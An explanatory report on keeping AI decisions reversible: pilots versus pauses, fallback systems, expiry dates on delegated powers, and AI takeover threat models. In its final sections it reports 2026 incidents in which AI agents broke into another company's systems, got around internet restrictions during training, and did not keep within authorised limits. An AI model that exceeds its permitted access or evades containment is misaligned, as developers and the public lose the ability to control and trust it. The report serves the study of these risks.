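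Several writers recommend limited trials. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans prefers small experiments to a pause and wants to make AI adoption easier to reverse. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators decide whether to release a system immediately or test it first, then release or withdraw it based on the results. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats a pilot as a third choice for companies, besides full adoption and waiting. These trials work best when the harm appears at a small scale. A trial at one bank could show whether an AI system makes good loans, but not what would happen to a government's tax base if every employer replaced its workers with AI.

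It is also unclear when to pause for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that stronger models may make this research more productive, while what researchers learn from today's models may lose value as AI advances. If each step in capability halves the value of that knowledge, an eighth of it is left after three steps. Waiting would avoid this loss, but AI would go through those three steps without the protection that earlier research could have given.

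### When waiting is also irreversible

Delay can do irreversible harm. If better medicine arrives a year late, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Over the very long run, a delay does far less harm than a permanent loss, but that doesn't help the people who die. In the court example, if the first decade of AI courts were worth 13 instead of 10, perhaps because they saved some lives, the government should adopt them immediately.

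While the government waits, a hostile country might also become permanently dominant. If that would bring the same loss of 60, a 3% chance of it is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill acknowledges that if one country slowed its AI development, another would have a strong reason to race ahead. But he thinks most leaders wouldn't want an economy that doubled every six months, since they might lose power in the upheaval. They could also watch one another and respond to cheating, which makes cooperation easier than if each side had only one chance to choose. The United States and China might, for instance, each pledge to limit how many power stations they build a year, though improvements in software would be much harder to control.

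Waiting has a greater downside when progress is fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A year's pause would postpone ten years' worth of inventions while giving people only one more year to think. But people who don't pause will have to make irreversible decisions with very little thought.

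It isn't sensible to keep every option open, because one of those options is for somebody to seize power. In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values and liberal democracy to survive in the long run. But an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, such as amendments that citizens have approved by vote.

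This is a better goal than either total flexibility or total stability, but somebody has to decide whose decisions count. If the founders exclude some people, the institution could preserve that exclusion for millions of years. Citizens could also vote to give up their power permanently. Requiring three separate votes, ten years apart, would help protect against this. If each vote had an independent 5% chance of approving the surrender, the chance of all three approving it would be one in 8,000. That chance would be much higher if the same propaganda influenced every vote.

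### Measures to keep recovery possible

The value of these measures depends on how people might lose control. AI systems might seize power, people might lose influence gradually, or a dictator might use AI to control everyone else.

**Tested fallback systems** would let hospitals, courts and power stations keep working without AI. They need regular tests because a fallback often depends on many parts working at once. If a hospital relies on five backup procedures and each has an independent 90% chance of working, all five work only 59% of the time. Keeping these procedures separate from the AI systems they replace would be safest. Sienicki and Sienicki note that preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure, so one failure could damage both.

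A fallback would help most against gradual disempowerment, because people could stop using AI without losing essential services. It could also help people shut down AI systems during an attempted takeover. After a successful takeover, it would probably be useless, because the AI rulers could dismantle it.

Gans suggests that governments fund several kinds of AI, so that they can switch if the dominant kind turns out to be harmful. A fallback could therefore be another AI system instead of a group of people. Such a fallback might protect people from a flaw in one design, but it wouldn't reduce their dependence on AI in general.

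He also proposes a digital library with tamper-proof timestamps to protect historical records from forgery. This could help people under a dictatorship, or after a gradual loss of influence, learn how their ancestors governed themselves. But a record with an authentic timestamp could still be false, and a dictator could block access to the library.

**Retained human expertise** would make fallbacks usable, and regular practice can slow the loss of skill. This too would help mainly against gradual disempowerment. Keeping human soldiers and police would also make a country harder for a dictator to control, since they could refuse orders, but they would be less useful against AI systems much more capable than them.

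**Expiry dates on delegated powers** would force people to decide regularly whether AI should keep them. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after twenty years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. More recently, Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, began under temporary agreements. Negotiations to replace them began after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

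Expiry dates could help against gradual disempowerment, and against a leader who gained emergency powers over AI and wanted to keep them. They would not stop an AI that ignored the law. They also work only if people keep a fallback. If no human judges remained when the AI courts' mandate expired, parliament would have to renew it, and the expiry date would be a formality.

**Amendable rules for AI systems** could prevent outdated values from becoming permanent, which would help against gradual disempowerment. They would help against a takeover only if AI systems accepted the amendments. They could also make a dictatorship more likely, because whoever could amend the rules could tell every AI system to obey him. MacAskill recommends requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having several branches of government oversee it.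 It would make sense to keep most rules easy to amend but make these protections very hard to remove.

**Delaying claims on space** would mainly help prevent a dictatorship. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed enough of it could outgrow everyone else without a war. MacAskill suggests making claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Countries could also agree now to limits on the use of space that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. These rules might keep resources available for people who gradually lost influence and later regained it, but AI systems that had seized power would have little reason to obey them.

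None of these measures would help people much after a hostile AI takeover. Their best hope would be that developers had given the AI some concern for humanity. MacAskill imagines an AI that takes over without violence and leaves people with a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it controls everything beyond the solar system.

### Whether developers can still step back

OpenAI held back its AI development several times in 2026. In July, a swarm of its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. It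 began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI would stop all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

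This is good evidence that a leading developer can still stop for weeks, even with strong competitors. The shelved release also illustrates the value of waiting. OpenAI learned about a danger from its own tests, before customers depended on the model, and gave up only the benefits of releasing it in October.

But these pauses followed problems that OpenAI had noticed. An AI that hid its aims, or a slow loss of human influence, might give no such warning. The pauses were also OpenAI's own decisions. The White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

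Anthropic changed its policy in the other direction. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Yet in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. So a company may still pause part of its work after giving up a promise to pause all of it. But dropping the pledge suggests that competition makes developers less willing to commit in advance to a long and costly pause.

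All these companies were holding back work that nobody outside depended on yet. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that thousands of hospitals and government offices already used every day. A government could test how much harder by asking a few offices to work without their AI systems for a month and measuring how much of their normal work they could still do.
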